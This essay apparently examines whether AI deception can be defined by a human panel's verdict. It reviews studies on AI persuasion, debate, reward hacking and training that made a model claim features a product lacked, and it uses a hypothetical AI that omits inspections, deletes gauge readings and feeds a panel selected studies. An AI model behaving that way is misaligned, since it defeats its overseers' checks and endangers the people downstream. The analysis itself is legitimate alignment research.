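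AI's influence looks more benign when nobody tells it to persuade. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and had most of them discuss policy proposals, 65 in all, with one of six language models. They compared the changes in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read balanced briefings, questioned competing experts and talked the issues over in small groups. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. People who chatted with the models about travel showed no such pattern.

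This is encouraging, but a deliberative poll is a stand-in for good judgement and doesn't show which policy is right. Hewitt and colleagues point out that similar changes can also have different causes. Nor does the similarity show whether influence is legitimate because it tracks the truth. On a ten-point scale, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. If so, eleven private conversations with an AI could leave a panel as divided as before, even if its average opinion moved in a sensible direction.

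### Two AIs instead of one

If an AI can argue for a falsehood as well as for the truth, a natural remedy is to give it an opponent. In the safety method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge can question the AI. The dam panel's situation resembles consultancy.

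Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested AI debate and a single AI adviser on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Their five experiments on people produced 507 judgments. Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They were right 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent after it. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

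*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4 per cent before, 60.0 after). Among judges who began with mainstream views, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right.

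Debate therefore helps people somewhat. Guessing between two statements gives 50 per cent accuracy, so the judges in Carro and colleagues' study finished only modestly above chance. When the researchers asked about a related claim after the debate instead of the same one, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant.

A second AI at the dam could tell the panel about the fifth inspection that the first AI left out. It would need access to the archive and a reason to look, and two copies of one model might overlook the same things. Success would also be hard to measure. Carro and colleagues could score their judges because they knew which statement was true, but scoring a panel on B in the same way would first require deciding what a fair report contains.

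### When training rewards approval

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue for. The collapse argument is instead about an AI that learns to persuade because its training rewards favorable verdicts. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found early evidence that this can happen. Language models trained with human feedback became better at convincing evaluators than at being right.

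Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a similar effect in a simulated shop. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. A customer asks an AI assistant whether a product has some feature, which the assistant may or may not know. The researchers tested the language model Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction. When the assistant had information showing that the product lacked the feature, it claimed the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before the training and 67.9 per cent after. When the assistant had no information either way, such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

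Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking it separately about each product. They conclude that training mainly stopped the model from reporting the facts, rather than confusing it about them. Llama-3-8b is small and old by the standards of 2026, and a customer's immediate satisfaction is a cruder target than the considered verdict of a panel with the raw readings. But neither the customer's satisfaction nor the panel's approval depends directly on the facts.

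Later work suggests that the training method matters. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which training through debate led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) than a standard method did. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with a weaker AI as the judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

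### Can people tell when an AI misleads them?

Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to asking the question the panel faces about B. After each conversation in their experiments, they asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and separately ran the partner's claims through an automated fact-checker. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to people's sense that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Mistakes by the fact-checker would push that figure towards zero, so the real relation may be somewhat stronger. But inaccurate claims also left people feeling they had learned a lot, just as accurate ones did. If the immediate verdict of such people defined deception, a persuader who made things up would count as about as honest as one who did not.

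People also disagree about subtler faults. Akbulut and colleagues had experts, laypeople and an AI judge look for manipulative techniques in a small set of difficult examples. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was −0.046 between experts and laypeople and 0.15 between experts and the AI judge. So, at least in hard cases, a panel of engineers and a panel of residents might give quite different verdicts before any AI tried to influence them.

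One possible solution is to have an AI judge explain the fault and ask people to confirm its ruling. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they validated an AI judge that looked for four faults in AI assistants' answers. In their main study, 1,200 people judged 30 answers without seeing the AI judge's opinion, with ten people assessing each answer for each fault. In a further study, 300 people saw the AI judge's ruling and reasoning before saying whether they agreed.

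| Fault | AI judge matched the majority, reasoning hidden | Majority agreed with the AI judge, reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 70% | 100% |
| Paltering | 70% | 100% |
| Weasel words | 83% | 100% |
| Unverified claims | 90% | 100% |

Liang and colleagues concede that seeing the reasoning probably anchored people, drawing them towards the answer in front of them. The comparison is rough, since the two studies asked different questions and may not have used the same 30 answers. Some of the extra agreement may also be justified, because a good explanation can help a reader notice a misleading omission. The AI judge's verdicts were not random, since in the main study they matched the majority's every time at least eight of the ten people agreed.

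Unanimous majorities after the explanation can't show how many people learned something and how many deferred. The study is therefore a real case of a contaminated check, because the people who were supposed to test the judge's reliability had first read its argument. The dam panel would face the same problem if, before voting, it asked an AI to explain why B was fair, and the problem would be worse if that AI had also written B.

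### Why a larger panel may not help

A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century gives some reason to hope that a bigger group would be harder to fool. Suppose that each of the eleven members is right about a report 70 per cent of the time, and that they judge independently, so that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of eleven. Adding this up for *k* from 6 to 11 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 92 per cent.

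By the same calculation, a larger panel is less likely to reach the right verdict if an argument from the AI makes each member right less than half the time. If each member is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority of an eleven-member panel is right about 37 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-member panel only about 16 per cent. This is because adding members makes the group's verdict follow the more common opinion more reliably, and that opinion is now wrong.

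| How often each member is right | Majority of 11 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 62.4% | 80% | 99% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 95% on half of the reports, 45% on the other half | 68% | 58% |

The 45 per cent is an assumption. The 62.4 per cent in the second row is the accuracy of the quiz takers whom human persuaders misled, and a large panel still does very well at that level. Persuasion makes a larger panel a disadvantage only if it pushes individual accuracy below one half. That is more likely on unfamiliar questions, where people may be near or below one half before anyone argues with them, as the judges in Carro and colleagues' study were.

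The last row drops the assumption of independence, because members who all read the same report will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of the AI's reports are slanted to persuade, and that each member correctly judges 95 per cent of the plain reports but only 45 per cent of the slanted ones. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time on average, but the majority verdict of eleven members is right only 68 per cent of the time, and that of 101 members only 58 per cent. As the panel grows, it gets nearly all the plain reports right and nearly all the slanted ones wrong, so its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent.

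Giving members different sources would help keep one argument from misleading all of them at once. An engineer who inspects the dam herself may improve the verdict more than ninety people who have read the report. How a group combines its opinions also matters. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among human judges who had read a debate raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result among their group methods.

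Discussion among similar judges was riskier. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges. They found that in panels without diversity, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the members who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

None of these studies measured verdicts on deception after long reflection, so nobody knows which row of the table describes a panel that has to judge B. The people who checked the AI judge for Liang and colleagues typically spent five to eight minutes on the task, and they were judging answers given to somebody else. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants straight after the conversation whether the persuader had lied. Months later, they asked again about the policies and the donations, but not about the lying. By then, a person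 whose opinion had drifted back might recognise that the AI had misled her, or she might have forgotten the conversation and still think it was fair. None of the studies gave a group the raw evidence and several weeks to consider it, and then asked whether an AI had deceived its members.

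## The verdict after full information and reflection

Without waiting for that experiment, defenders of the group-verdict standard can define deception by the verdict the group would reach if it had all the evidence and plenty of time, even if it never gets either. On this version, statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", is deceptive if and only if an idealised panel would conclude that it is. This panel is the same eleven people, except that they know more and have thought for longer.

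This change deals with simple ignorance. If the real panel accepts B because nobody mentioned the fifth inspection, its acceptance no longer determines the verdict, since the idealised panel would know about the crack. It is less clear that the change deals with persuasion.

### From one ideal observer to eleven

Philosophers developed the idea for ethics. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake in the case and is consistent, but otherwise is a normal person. The observer can't start out knowing the moral facts, because the definition would then use wrongness to explain wrongness.

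Full-information theories apply a similar test to what is good for a particular person, which they say depends on what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. The marriage would not be good for her. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who let people acquainted with both options decide which was better, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls among its later supporters.

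With a group rather than a single observer, one could inform the eleven members separately and count their votes, or let them talk first, as consensus theories of truth would have them do. The information will also change some members more than others. A course on water pressure in foundations would teach an engineer little, but a farmer who now defers to her might start arguing with her. The idealised panel could therefore have a different balance of opinion from the real one even before anyone reads the report.

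### Concrete conditions and empty ones

Anyone using the definition has to say what makes a panel ideal. The conditions must be specific and must not presuppose the answer, as Crispin Wright required for colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he chose ordinary viewing conditions over ideal ones for this reason. "Ideal conditions for judging colour" would just mean the conditions under which people get colours right.

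Wright thought that moral judgments could not meet the requirement. His example is the judgment that someone's remark was culpably insensitive. A good judge would examine the speaker's motives and the consequences the speaker could have foreseen, pay full attention, and make no mistake of logic or non-moral fact. But a callous person could do all of that, so Wright adds that the judge must be morally suitable, for instance by accepting the right moral principles. Who counts as morally suitable is itself a moral question. The judges' verdict therefore can't determine the moral facts, because choosing the judges already relies on some of those facts.

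Judging whether a risk report is fair is more like judging Jones's remark than judging the colour of a tomato. The table lists some possible conditions on the idealised panel.

| Condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| The members have every gauge reading and inspection report | The AI can persuade them that the missing ones didn't matter |
| They have six months to think | They may spend the six months applying a standard that the AI taught them |
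| They are as intelligent and well trained as the best dam engineers | The AI may have written the training material, and clever people can still adopt a bad standard |
| Nobody has manipulated them | Somebody must already know which influences were manipulative |
| They have a proper sense of what readers need to know | This is most of what the verdict on B was supposed to settle |
| They have whatever it takes to judge rightly | The condition guarantees the right answer on any subject, so it explains nothing about deception |

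The first three conditions are concrete, but a persuader can satisfy them all and still corrupt the verdict. The last three would prevent this, but they make the definition circular or empty. Under the final condition, even statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit", would be true if and only if the panel judged it true, although the water pressure doesn't depend on the panel.

Full information may not protect people from persuasion, because acquiring some of it can itself change their values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods and no errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If full information includes having read the novel, then her idealised self is an egoist who would say that the book opened her eyes, while her present self would call it brainwashing. Carlsmith asks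 which of them is right, and it is hard to see what fact could settle the matter.

The AI at the dam could write something similar, such as an accurate and moving essay about people who suffered in needless evacuations, which leads its readers to think that a good report spares people minor worries. Members accept B if they read the essay and reject B otherwise. If "all the information" includes the essay, the AI gets B accepted. Leaving the essay out requires a reason. The obvious one is that the essay would corrupt the members' judgment, but that assumes the verdict they reach after reading it is wrong.

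Training that rewards favourable verdicts tries many arguments and reinforces the ones that work, so concrete conditions have to do more than work most of the time. A defender could reply that Wright's conditions for judging colour only make a correct judgment likely, but that is enough only if nothing is searching for the exceptions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each argument for a slanted report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning over the idealised panel, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* arguments works is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 63 per cent for 1,000 arguments and over 99 per cent for 5,000.

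The developers couldn't train the AI on the idealised panel's verdicts, because the panel is hypothetical. They would have to train it on forecasts of those verdicts. As Sobel notes, critics of full-information theories often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Real people or another AI would have to guess, and the AI being trained could gain by persuading whoever made the guess.

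### Three ways to choose a procedure

If no list of conditions is obviously right, there may still be a principled way to pick one. Carlsmith looks for such a way in the case of an individual's values. He had been inclined to accept that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He considers three ways of choosing the process that produces this idealised version, and finds problems with all of them.

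One way is to find a process of reflection that is best regardless of what anybody thinks of it. The most likely candidate is giving the person full information, since she would then have nothing more to learn. But if facts alone can't determine what she should want, having all of them won't resolve a conflict between two things she wants. The order in which she learns them may also change her verdict. The process must also specify things the facts don't settle, such as how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions.

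Full information could also make the idealised person unrecognisable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which prefers a world of intricate light patterns to one full of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms he would understand. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong. This worry is weaker for the dam panel, which only needs to know about one dam. But somebody has to decide which facts about the dam are relevant, and that decision can favour one verdict.

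Another way is to let people's actual attitudes decide. The panel's members would say which process of reflection they trust, and everyone would accept its result. But the members may disagree. Carlsmith compares asking them to settle the disagreement by an ideal process to telling a group split over voting methods to vote by the best method.

This approach also implies that the members can't choose the wrong process, because their choice defines the right one. Suppose they choose a process and then learn that it would lead them to conclude that omissions never matter. They could reasonably take this as a sign that they had chosen badly, but the approach rules that out. An AI that had persuaded them to trust briefings it wrote would have fixed the result in advance.

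The remaining option is to use the process that people would choose if they were idealised. This is circular unless someone specifies how to idealise them for that choice. One could require only that the process be self-ratifying, meaning that people who have gone through it approve of it. Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who can brainwash a person into wanting nothing but paperclips can probably also make that person see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Similarly, a panel that has spent six months in the AI's seminars on risk may well approve of them.

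Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step. He sees no reason to stop at ten copies, a thousand years, or one layer of review.

One respondent to Carlsmith proposed taking small steps instead, with the people affected approving each step before they take it. A panel might first ask for the raw readings, then use them to decide whether it needs an outside engineer. This is sensible when the early steps fix obvious defects, as getting the readings would. The same respondent warned that early steps can shift the balance of power within a group, and that the easy improvements soon run out.

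Carlsmith concludes that a person can treat her possible idealised selves as advisers, but still has to choose which of them to follow. A regulator could likewise make a choice and stipulate that the panel gets the raw readings and thirty days. This rule would be usable, and the regulator could revise it when it went wrong, but it would be a concrete condition like those in the first half of the table and would have the same weakness.

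### Why idealise at all?

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that people's responses determine a fact should prefer idealised responses to actual ones. Sobel quotes his example of a watch. People who want to know the time have good reason to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and there would be no reason to improve the watch.

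The evidential reading of the group-verdict standard can explain why the panel should be better informed. Better information makes the panel a better detector of deception, just as a new battery makes a watch a better guide to the time. On the constitutive reading, the panel's verdict determines whether B is deceptive, so better information doesn't bring the panel closer to an independent truth. Defenders of this reading could say that informed verdicts match our intuitions better. Enoch replies that many possible theories would match them equally well, so a theory needs further support.

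Sobel thinks there is a good reason that doesn't assume a right answer. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful experimenter has them clean their palate between samples, changes the order of the flavours and makes sure they are equally hungry each time. These steps ensure that the person responds to what each ice cream is really like, without assuming that any flavour is the best. Sobel argues that a desire based on false beliefs about an option is in a sense a desire for something else.

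His reply applies quite well to the panel. A member who approves of the report without knowing about the fifth inspection approves of an imagined report that lists everything the inspectors found. Telling her about the inspection lets her judge the actual report, which is worth doing even if there is no independent fact about fairness. But Sobel's reasoning doesn't exclude persuasion. The member who has read the essay on evacuations may know every detail of the report, in which case she is responding to the actual report and the AI has changed only what she wants from a report.

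Enoch disagreed and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But he had already accepted, as Sobel reports, that his criticism doesn't apply to people who openly offer an idealised definition as a reform of existing usage. Developers and regulators who define AI deception are mostly doing this. They are writing a rule, so they can idealise because it makes the rule work better, but they still have to say which idealisation does that and for what purpose.

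Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes on philosophy, suggested to Carlsmith that the idealised view of values might be a placeholder until people understand morality better. He compared it to defining what one should believe in mathematics or science as whatever an idealised version of oneself would believe. Such a definition might have been reasonable when people were much more confused about those subjects, but more direct accounts now exist. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this suggestion but had come to doubt that "do your idealisation procedure" describes anything definite enough to rely on.

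For deception, the idealised verdict is probably best used as a placeholder until someone produces a better definition. It reminds people that the present panel may be wrong.

### Judges whom nobody can mislead

Idealising the judges causes a further problem specific to deception. Suppose the idealised panel reads the slanted report and must answer "Does this report mislead you?" The members know every reading the report leaves out, so it doesn't mislead them. An outright lie wouldn't mislead them either. With this question, no statement by an AI would count as deceptive, because full information removes the false beliefs that deception consists in.

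Shope (1978) named the general mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in some ideal-observer theories. Informing the panel removes the false beliefs that the panel was meant to judge, just as switching on the light removed the chameleon's red color.

Wright's remedy for the chameleon is to apply the definition only while the right conditions hold. Here, that would exclude every real panel, since none is fully informed. *The chameleon's revenge* (2011) argues that this remedy still allows other counterexamples.

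The natural solution is to keep the idealised judges but ask them whether the report deceived the eleven people in its real audience, but this requires a concept of deception, which the definition was supposed to supply. The judges know what each member came to believe, including that one wrongly concluded that the dam would survive an earthquake and another that no inspection had found a crack. They have to apply a concept of deception to call the second belief the result of deception and the first an ordinary misunderstanding.

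The lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) quote a similar objection to Wright from the philosopher Mark Johnston. A belief that something is red can help determine which things are red only if the belief already has some content. Likewise, the judges can't answer a question about deception unless the word already means something to them. If they can say what it means, we could use their account directly and consult them only about difficult cases.

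Johnston's second argument is about explanation. Saying that the judges would call the report deceptive because it is deceptive is informative if "deceptive" means that the report hid a crack from people who needed to know about it. But if "deceptive" only means that the judges would call it so, the explanation is circular. The argument assumes that statements known to be equivalent by definition can replace each other in explanations. That seems plausible, and the argument suggests that a definition should mention whatever the judges are responding to.

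The defender can answer that competent speakers already have an ordinary concept of deception, just as they have one of red, and that the definition only specifies whose use of it counts. This answer works for clear cases such as the hidden crack, but less well for borderline reports, where a definition is most needed. The experts and laypeople in Akbulut and colleagues' study disagreed about manipulation in such cases. More information might lead such groups to agree, or each group might still apply its own idea of manipulation to the better evidence.

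Asking the idealised judges whether they would have wanted the real panel to receive a different report would avoid the word "deception", but their answer would not show whether the AI had deceived the panel. People can object to a report because it is dull or badly organised, and they can approve of a lie. Suppose a harmless reading would frighten the real panel into emptying the reservoir during a drought. Fully informed judges might prefer the AI to hide the reading, but hiding it would still be deceptive.

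The judges may also struggle to tell how a report strikes people who know less than they do. Sobel argued that nobody could get an accurate impression of all her possible first kisses, because after several she could no longer experience one as somebody who had never been kissed. Similarly, a judge who knows about the crack can't read "all four spring inspections found no cracks" as a newcomer would, so she has to work out its effect indirectly. Showing the report to new readers and asking them about the dam would probably be more reliable, and it wouldn't require ideal judges.

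Tarsney's definition avoids most of this because it relies on a reader's considered beliefs about the dam, not on anyone's judgment about deception. This works well for "Did any inspection find a crack?", but for "How worried should we be?" the belief she would reach after deliberating may depend on which arguments the AI has given her.

### Checking the idealisation against a gauge

For Statement A, the verdict of an idealised panel can be checked against an independent fact. Suppose a panel with all the raw data and a month to think concludes that the dam meets the safety limit, and the engineer's gauge then shows that it doesn't. The members would look for the fault, perhaps an error in how they combined the readings, and change the procedure. After a hundred such checks, they would know fairly well which conditions help a panel judge water pressure.

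One could choose the procedure with the best record on statements like A and then use it for B. Carlsmith considers a general version of this plan, in which people reason about values with the methods that succeed in physics or mathematics. He asks why methods that are good at finding an independent truth should have authority where there isn't one.

A more practical reason for doubt is that two procedures can be equally accurate about the dam's pressure and still disagree about whether B is deceptive. Suppose both judge 95 out of 100 pressure statements correctly. In one, members read about past dam failures before needless evacuations, and in the other they read the same material in the opposite order. The first procedure finds B deceptive by eight votes to three, and the second clears it by seven to four. Their records on pressure are identical, so we can't use them to choose between the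 verdicts. If the AI arranges the reading list, it can choose the order that clears its report.

Parts of B can still be checked. The archive shows whether the report left out an inspection, and tests can show whether the old gauges are reliable. A fully informed panel would therefore notice if the AI's argument about old gauges rested on a false claim about them. To persuade that panel, the AI would have to change how much the members care about certain risks, or how much they expect a report to tell them. The fully informed verdict is better than the ordinary one because the AI can no longer use its easiest methods of persuasion.

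Different idealisations may also agree on a lot. Carlsmith expects his possible idealised selves to differ on many things, but doubts that many of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. Similarly, almost any reasonable procedure would probably condemn a report that hid a crack in the dam. Agreement among procedures is some evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary details, as long as the AI hasn't influenced all of them in the same way. When procedures disagree, for instance about whether a single high reading belonged on the first page, the idealised standard gives no answer until somebody picks one.

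## The verdict reached in free discussion

One can also keep the eleven panel members as they are and imagine them having a better discussion. On this version of the group-verdict standard, statement B, "this report gives a fair picture of the risks", is deceptive if and only if the panel, after discussing it freely and as equals, would conclude that it is deceptive. This avoids having to decide how clever or well informed an ideal member would be. Philosophers have proposed similar accounts of truth. Two of the best-known proponents, Hilary Putnam and Jürgen Habermas, later gave them up for reasons that are also relevant to deception.

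### Truth as what inquiry would settle on

In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed" by everyone who investigates. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) quotes the passage, in which people start with opposed views and a force outside themselves carries them to the same conclusion. Peirce later also described truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry, according to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018).

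Peirce thought people needed evidence as well as discussion to reach agreement. He wrote that the conclusion investigators finally reach "depends entirely upon the observations", and that no correct argument can reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. This rule would help the dam panel with one part of B. If the AI argues that the old gauges are unreliable but cites no new test of them, the members have a reason to reject the argument. The rule doesn't help when the AI argues that high readings are nothing to worry about, because that argument doesn't claim to reveal a fact.

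In 1981, Putnam called truth an idealisation of rational acceptability, meaning that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to frictionless surfaces, because people can't reach them or even be certain they have come close. He was reacting against the idea that a theory could pass every test people have and still be false.

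In 1990 he explained that he had never meant one set of conditions to suit every question. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, he would need to be in the room with enough light, good eyesight and a clear head, and nobody must have drugged or hypnotised him. The last condition excludes some improper influences without mentioning chairs, so one can check it before knowing whether a chair is there. For B, the possible influences include arguments, essays and reading lists, and it is much harder to say which of those are improper without first deciding what a fair report contains.

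Wright discusses a problem for all definitions of this kind. The statement "this panel will never discuss the dam under ideal conditions" is very probably true. But if the panel did discuss the dam under ideal conditions, its members would notice that the statement was false, so the definition makes it false now. That implies that the ideal discussion will take place one day, which a definition of truth shouldn't be able to guarantee.

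Putnam gave up his account for a simpler reason. In lectures published in 1994, he pointed out that the sentence "Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe" may be true even if nobody can ever establish that it is. If it is true, that is just because she killed them. People still find out about killings by gathering evidence and arguing about it, but some killings leave too little evidence to settle who did it.

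Deception can also leave too little evidence for the panel to detect it. Suppose the AI deletes a high reading before anyone has seen it and then reports that no reading passed the limit. The panel could discuss the report freely for a year and still clear it, although the AI had deceived them. Wright thinks one can keep a link between truth and judgment by considering what people would believe if they were well placed to judge, which in the Borden case might mean having witnessed the killing. Someone well placed to judge the AI's report would have seen the gauge before the deletion, but free discussion can't put the panel's members in that position.

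### Habermas's conditions for a free discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave discussion a larger role. In the early 1970s he held that a statement is true if everyone else would potentially agree to it. Actual agreement isn't enough, because people may agree out of fear or because nobody let the critics speak. The agreement had to be one that people would reach in what he called an ideal speech situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four conditions that he later considered most important:

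- The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal voice.
- Participants are free to give their honest opinion "without deception or self-deception".
- The process and its rules contain no coercion.

The third condition makes this approach circular as a definition of deception. B would be deceptive if and only if the panel would conclude, in a discussion without deception, that it is. One must already know what deception is to tell whether a discussion meets this condition. The condition is less of a problem for a theory of truth, because one can usually say what honest speech is without settling which of the speakers' opinions are true.

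One could replace the third condition with a rule that participants say only what they believe. That rule requires honesty, as this report uses the word, without mentioning deception. But an AI that takes part in the discussion can follow the rule and still mislead the panel by listing only the low readings, each of which it believes. If the AI stays out, the members can still honestly repeat what it taught them. When one member tells the others that small cracks are normal in old concrete, she and the ten who agree with her all believe it.

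Habermas thought that settling whether speakers are sincere requires comparing what they say about themselves with how they behave, rather than discussing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a son who says he loves his parents but ignores them, which is a reason to doubt him whatever he says in his defence. Similarly, the AI's handling of the relief drains may reveal more about its sincerity than a debate about its report would. Habermas's theory therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to define deception by agreement.

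### What Habermas kept

Habermas soon saw problems with defining truth by consensus, and he never let his main essay on the theory, from 1973, appear in English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory neglected the fact that truth can go beyond what people can justify. He came to hold that the objective world makes statements true, and that people turn to discussion when practical difficulties or new circumstances cast doubt on what they took for granted.

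He also came to dislike the phrase "ideal speech situation", because it suggested a state that real discussions must match or at least approach. He now described the four conditions as assumptions people must make to treat a discussion as a serious test of a claim. Real discussions rarely satisfy them, and nobody can certify that one has. People may regard the outcome as reasonable only if they examine how the discussion went and find no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument, manipulation or self-deception.

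For the dam panel, this turns the four conditions into a list of faults, any of which is a reason to reopen the verdict if found. That is a sensible way to run a panel, but it doesn't define deception, because manipulation is one of the faults and somebody has to be able to recognise it.

Habermas still defined moral rightness by agreement. On his view, a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a reasonable discussion, and he wanted people to hold such discussions, not just imagine them. A defender of the group-verdict standard could argue that the fairness of a report is more like moral rightness than like water pressure. Perhaps reports ought to list every reading above the limit because everyone who lives with the dam could accept a rule that requires it.

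This is probably the most promising use of agreement for B. It would also include people downstream, whom a panel of eleven may not represent. But agreeing on a rule doesn't settle whether a particular report broke it, and an AI that deletes a reading breaks the rule even if nobody finds out. Habermas's conditions also apply to the discussion that produces the rule, so the people writing it need some idea of deception before they start.

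### Acceptance that power has produced

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that states owe a justification to the people they coerce. He pointed out that coercive power can drill people into accepting it. His critical theory principle is that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is supposed to justify produced that acceptance. He called the principle sound but admitted that it is hard to decide what "produced by" covers.

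In an earlier book, Williams had criticised Habermas's ideal speech situation, a discussion free of illegitimate power but not of all power. Persuasion is itself a form of power, and a good teacher exercises a lot of it over pupils who have to be there. Williams saw no reason to think anyone could say in general terms, before a discussion began, which kinds of power would be illegitimate. He proposed that people test a belief they already hold by asking whether they would give it up if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

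He imagined disadvantaged people asking themselves why they think their society is just. The dam panel could reason in the same way:

1. The members believe that the AI's reports are fair.
2. They realise that they believe this only because the AI has taught them, report by report, what a fair report contains.
3. They see that the AI is a reliable teacher of this subject only if its own reports are fair.
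4. They learn that its developers reward it for accepted reports, which would explain its teaching even if the reports were slanted.

They now have no reason to rely on what the AI taught them, so under Williams's principle their acceptance of B doesn't count. A belief can pass the test even if someone powerful taught it. Children are compelled to learn mathematics at school, but the lessons also show them how to check the results, and teachers have no obvious motive for teaching false arithmetic. The panel is in a similar position with statement A, "the dam meets the safety limit", as long as the engineer has her gauge.

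The principle is about coercive power, but it also fits the panel well, which the AI persuades without coercing, if we read it as Aytac (2022) does in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Aytac argues that the principle guards against a kind of circular reasoning, in which people believe that a source is trustworthy because they rely on that same source.

Aytac also thinks the principle is too broad for judging states. Suppose a ruler discriminates against one group, and everyone else accepts the regime only because the discrimination leads them to identify with the ruler. The ruler's power produced their acceptance, so it fails Williams's test, but the ruler hasn't dominated them. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the power that produced it was exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept the regime.

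The original principle works better for deception. Suppose the AI keeps cutting off water to a rival valley, and several panel members start to see it as on their side and accept its reports out of loyalty. Under Aytac's revision, their acceptance would count because the AI has used no power over them. That may be right for judging whom the AI dominates, but their loyalty is not evidence that the reports are fair.

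But discounting the panel's acceptance doesn't make B deceptive. Williams thought a society could turn out to be unjust once its justification failed, because the disadvantaged already knew that others had more power and were better off. The panel knows no such fact. If the panel learned only from the AI, its acceptance of an accurate report is as worthless as its acceptance of a slanted one, so it has no verdict.

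### When the AI explains where the belief came from

Williams's test requires people to understand properly how they came to their belief. Suppose the members ask the AI why they now think small cracks are normal. It truthfully replies that it showed them twelve engineering studies over the past year, and it lists them. The AI also found thirty studies that treated such cracks as a warning, but it didn't pass those on. The members conclude that their belief came from good research, and they keep it.

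Before the test could help the members with B, they would have to decide whether the AI's reply gave a fair picture of how they formed the belief. That is the same sort of question as B, and asking the AI whether its reply was fair would only raise the question again.

Sources other than the AI could supply part of the history. An independent archive could log every search the AI runs and every document it sends to the panel, which would reveal the thirty missing studies. The developers could publish how they score the AI, which is all that the fourth step of the reasoning requires. The members could then apply a rough form of the test. But the log wouldn't show which documents changed anyone's mind, or whether a balanced selection would have led the members to the same opinion.

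The members also need a standard for judging the history, and Williams thought it was difficult to choose one. If they judge it by everything they currently believe, nearly any belief will pass, and at the dam some of their current beliefs came from the AI. Judging it entirely by an outsider's beliefs would add little to the outsider's opinion. Williams suggested that people start from their own beliefs and question them step by step, and he noted that an outside influence often prompts this questioning. At the dam, a visiting engineer might prompt it by being surprised that nobody has surveyed the cracks.

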